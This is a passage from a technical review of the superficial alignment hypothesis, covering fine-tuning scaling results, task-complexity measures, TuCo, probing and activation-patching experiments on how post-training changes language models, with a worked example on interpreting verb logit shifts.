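Across the two sizes, the new last layer recovered 58% of the gain on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA. It also reduced unsafe and toxic answers as much as full chat tuning did. It diverged very little from the chat model in the first ten tokens of an answer, but the divergence persisted later. URIAL did much worse here than in Lin and colleagues' ratings, closing only 6% of the gap on GSM8K for the 7-billion-parameter model.

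In one of the paper's examples, the new last layer corrected only part of the base model's arithmetic. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With the new last layer, it found the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694.

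The original base and chat models had different top choices at 15 tokens of the chat model's answer. Most of these differences were in wording and layout, but at the 6 in the total, the base model's top choice was 8. It would have made this mistake even with the correct subtotals in its prefix, so comparing models on a shared prefix can still reveal a missing ability.

Averaging by word class can almost hide a large shift on a single important token. If an answer contained 40 numerals, and the crucial one had a log-ratio of +2 while the rest had 0, the average for numerals would be only +0.05. Averages also dilute the effect of capabilities that matter only in rare contexts. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier token comparisons suggested.

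### Results from larger training sets

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested the prediction that fine-tuning needs only a few examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a fitted constant.

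Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the Llama 3 models' mistakes. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. This is hard to reconcile with the view that further examples only teach format. They also report that total mathematical errors correlated closely with reasoning errors ($r^2 = 0.98$), but this adds little evidence because the correlation with formatting errors was nearly as high (0.93).

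Another of their experiments casts doubt on preference ratings as evidence. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either the 1,000 *LIMA* examples or 1,000 from the task itself.

| Measure | *LIMA* examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GSM8K answers preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step question accuracy | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step answers preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

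On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right a third as often. The evidence from *LIMA* and URIAL also relied on preferences or ratings, which are a better measure of whether people and AI judges like an answer than of whether its reasoning is correct. Lin and colleagues scored factuality separately, which reduces the problem for their results.

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's use of facts that it did not learn in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended and wrote a two-step question about each, such as one asking for the father of the most-streamed artist of 2023. With the event in the prompt, the pretrained model answered 34% of the questions correctly. A version first trained on multi-step questions that contained no information about the events answered 71% correctly.

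Some of the gain may come from learning to answer questions at all. The same model fine-tuned on the *LIMA* examples scored 48%, which suggests that format could account for 14 of the 37 points. The other 23 points more likely reflect a better ability to combine facts.

### Defining what the base model already had

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "capability". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a measurement. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task's complexity as

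$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model lets short programs do well on many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones.

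A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the pretrained OLMo 3 32B model to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without such a program, no pretrained model in the study had scored above 29.6%. The model reached 78.4% with about 151 kilobytes, and even the longest programs did not improve much on that. A model can therefore perform well with very little added information but need much more to gain the last few points, which makes the result from *LIMA* compatible with the continuing improvement that Raghavendra and colleagues found.

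The pretrained OLMo 3 7B model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, whereas the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. Part of this difference may come from the post-training data, which included GSM8K's training problems. The lengths are only upper limits, since shorter programs may reach the same scores.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to Chen and colleagues' test on similar grounds. Retraining only the last layer gave neither short programs nor high accuracy. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a single linear layer can recover, since a change deep inside the network could be simple, and retraining the last layer can alter many millions of numbers.

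A logit-shift table doesn't measure program length, because a short prompt can change thousands of predictions and a new skill may alter only one digit in each answer.

### Equal outputs from different internal changes

Two models can produce the same logits through different intermediate computations. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measures how much fine-tuning contributes to these computations. The models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the hidden state. At each layer, the method also gives the fine-tuned model's current hidden state to the corresponding layer of the base model. The base layer's output is the pre-training component (PTC), and the fine-tuned layer's output minus the PTC is the fine-tuning component (FTC).

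They add up each component over all the layers at the last token of the prompt. The Tuning Contribution, or TuCo, is

$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\lVert\sum_l \text{FTC}_l\rVert_1}{\lVert\sum_l \text{PTC}_l\rVert_1 + \lVert\sum_l \text{FTC}_l\rVert_1}$$

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute values.

For example, suppose the hidden state is one number that starts at 0. The base model's first layer adds 2, and its second layer adds whatever is needed to reach 4. Fine-tuning changes only the first layer, which now adds 5. The second layer then adds −1, so both models finish at 4 and give identical logits. The pre-training components sum to 2 − 1 = 1 and the fine-tuning components to 3, so TuCo is 0.75 even though the output shift is zero.

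Nuti and colleagues found a similar divergence in Llama 2 7B when they gave it prompts with increasing numbers of example refusals, followed by a harmless question. With more examples, the difference between the two models' final hidden states initially fell, while TuCo rose. TuCo can also miss changes, because fine-tuning components in different layers can cancel when added. It measures the size of the internal change but doesn't identify what the model learned.

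A change in answers may also reflect better use of information that the model already had. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read properties of a text from a model's activations. The probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, both with and without "not". Several base models failed to use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected the problem. Post-training must therefore have changed the answer logits considerably, although the base models already contained the information.

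In another task, models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Post-training made their answers worse on average, even though probes separated the texts well. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to one model's training data. Its answers improved for newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically reversed for chat messages. Averaging the shift in the answer word over all three kinds of text would combine the improvement on the first two with the reversal on chat messages.

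#### Exchanging activations between models

Cross-model activation patching tests which internal changes affect behaviour. The researcher runs both models on the same input, copies activations from one into the other, and checks whether the second model then behaves like the first. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), this identifies where information takes effect during a run, which may not be where training changed the weights.

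Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks, then swapped the stored activations used to attend to earlier tokens between the base and fine-tuned models. If the base model shows the new behaviour when given the fine-tuned model's activations, the change lies largely in how the fine-tuned model processed the earlier text. If it doesn't, the behaviour probably depends on using the changed weights while generating text.

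| Kind of training | Examples | Effect of copying into the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Response convention | Always answering in German, refusing every request | Mostly transferred |
| Disposition | Agreeing with false claims, harmful advice | Transferred to a substantial degree |
| Task capability | Converting Georgian spelling to pronunciation, extracting records | Mostly did not transfer |

Much of the transfer came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template, which were identical in every training example. Researchers can use this pattern to tell a new format from a new skill, but it isn't a strict rule. When training used a higher learning rate or changed all the weights, the fine-tuned model seemed to depend less on its stored activations for conventions. The categories also overlap, because one of the capabilities was producing records in a fixed data format.

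Zhou's *Same Targets, Different Computation* also exchanges parts between models, dividing each network into early and late layers and running all four combinations of base and tuned halves. At the first token on which the complete models disagree, it measures how much the tuned late layers raise the logit of the tuned model's choice relative to the base model's choice. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the average increase was 0.76 with the base model's early layers and 2.44 with the tuned ones, so most of the effect depended on changes to the early layers. For OpenMath2, a version of Llama trained on mathematics, the increases on mathematical prompts were 3.43 and 3.28, so its late layers had about the same effect with either set of early layers.

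Zhou also trained models to give identical answers in response to different instructions. One version learned from requests in ordinary language for formats such as plain text or JSON, and the other learned from meaningless codes for the same formats. Both complied at least 99.8% of the time on new examples, so their answers alone could not have revealed an internal difference. But the late layers of the version trained on codes depended more on its own early layers, by 5.6 logits for Qwen3-4B and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 8B.

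Two models can also differ internally when they are equally confident. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) compared predictions with the same final confidence and entropy, and found that the predictions settled in later layers in instruction-tuned models than in pretrained models.

### A worked case: verbs rise in instructions

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on repair guides, then scores the base and fine-tuned models on a collection of written instructions. The average log-ratio is +0.5 for verbs and +0.1 for all words. The developer hopes that the model has become better at choosing repair steps, but at least four explanations fit:

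- **Format:** the guides begin each step with a command, so "Check the valve" has gained on "You should check the valve".
- **Topic:** repair verbs such as "tighten" and "drain" have become more likely in general.
- **Sharpening:** verbs that were already likely have become more so.
- **New skill:** the model is better at choosing the action that the situation requires.

A useful test compares two verbs that fit the format and topic equally well when only one is correct. If a pipe is still under pressure, the next step should be to "release" the pressure, and it would be a mistake to "loosen" the joint. The developer subtracts one raw logit shift from the other:

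$$\Delta_{\text{release}} - \Delta_{\text{loosen}}$$

Subtracting the logit shift of "loosen" from that of "release" cancels the arbitrary constant in the logits, because both words are candidates at the same position. Suppose the base model gives "release" a probability of 0.1 and "loosen" 0.3. If fine-tuning only made commands or repair verbs more likely, both words would gain about equally and the difference would be near zero. Sharpening with a temperature of 0.5 would make the difference −1.1, since "loosen" was already more likely. If the model learned the correct step and the two probabilities swapped, the difference would be +2.2.

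A positive difference could still arise only because "release" is more common in the guides. The developer should therefore add a second situation, in which the pressure is gone and "loosen" is correct. A general preference for "release" would appear in both situations, whereas a model with the skill would favour "loosen" in the second.

The table gives a test for each pair of explanations.

| Pair | Test | Result expected from the first | Result expected from the second |
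|---|---|---|---|
| Format or topic | Score recipes written as commands and stories about repairs | Opening verbs rise in the recipes | Repair verbs rise in the stories |
| Format or sharpening | Find step openings where the base model strongly preferred "You" to a verb | The verb gains | The verb loses |
| Format or new skill | Show both models examples of steps written as commands, then check their chosen actions | Both choose equally well | The fine-tuned model chooses better |
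| Topic or sharpening | Fit a temperature, then compare repair verbs with other verbs of equal base probability | Only repair verbs keep a positive shift | Neither group does |
| Topic or new skill | Use the two pipe situations | Both verbs gain in both situations | The correct verb gains on the other in each |
| Sharpening or new skill | Use situations where the base model's first choice is wrong | The wrong verb gains | The correct verb overtakes it |

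More than one explanation may be true. To estimate how much each contributes, the developer could train a control model on the same guides with the actions swapped between steps. Its training text would contain the same verbs and commands equally often, but the model would learn little about which action belongs in which step. Experiments that vary the verbs in training text, like Iyer and Shani's, don't separate these explanations.

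If the average verb logit rises by 0.4 in the control and 0.5 in the original fine-tune, most of the shift is unrelated to choosing the right step. The remaining 0.1 could still include every case in which the model learned to release the pressure first. The developer would have to count correct repair steps to check whether the model had improved, and then give the base model a few worked examples to see whether it could already choose those steps.
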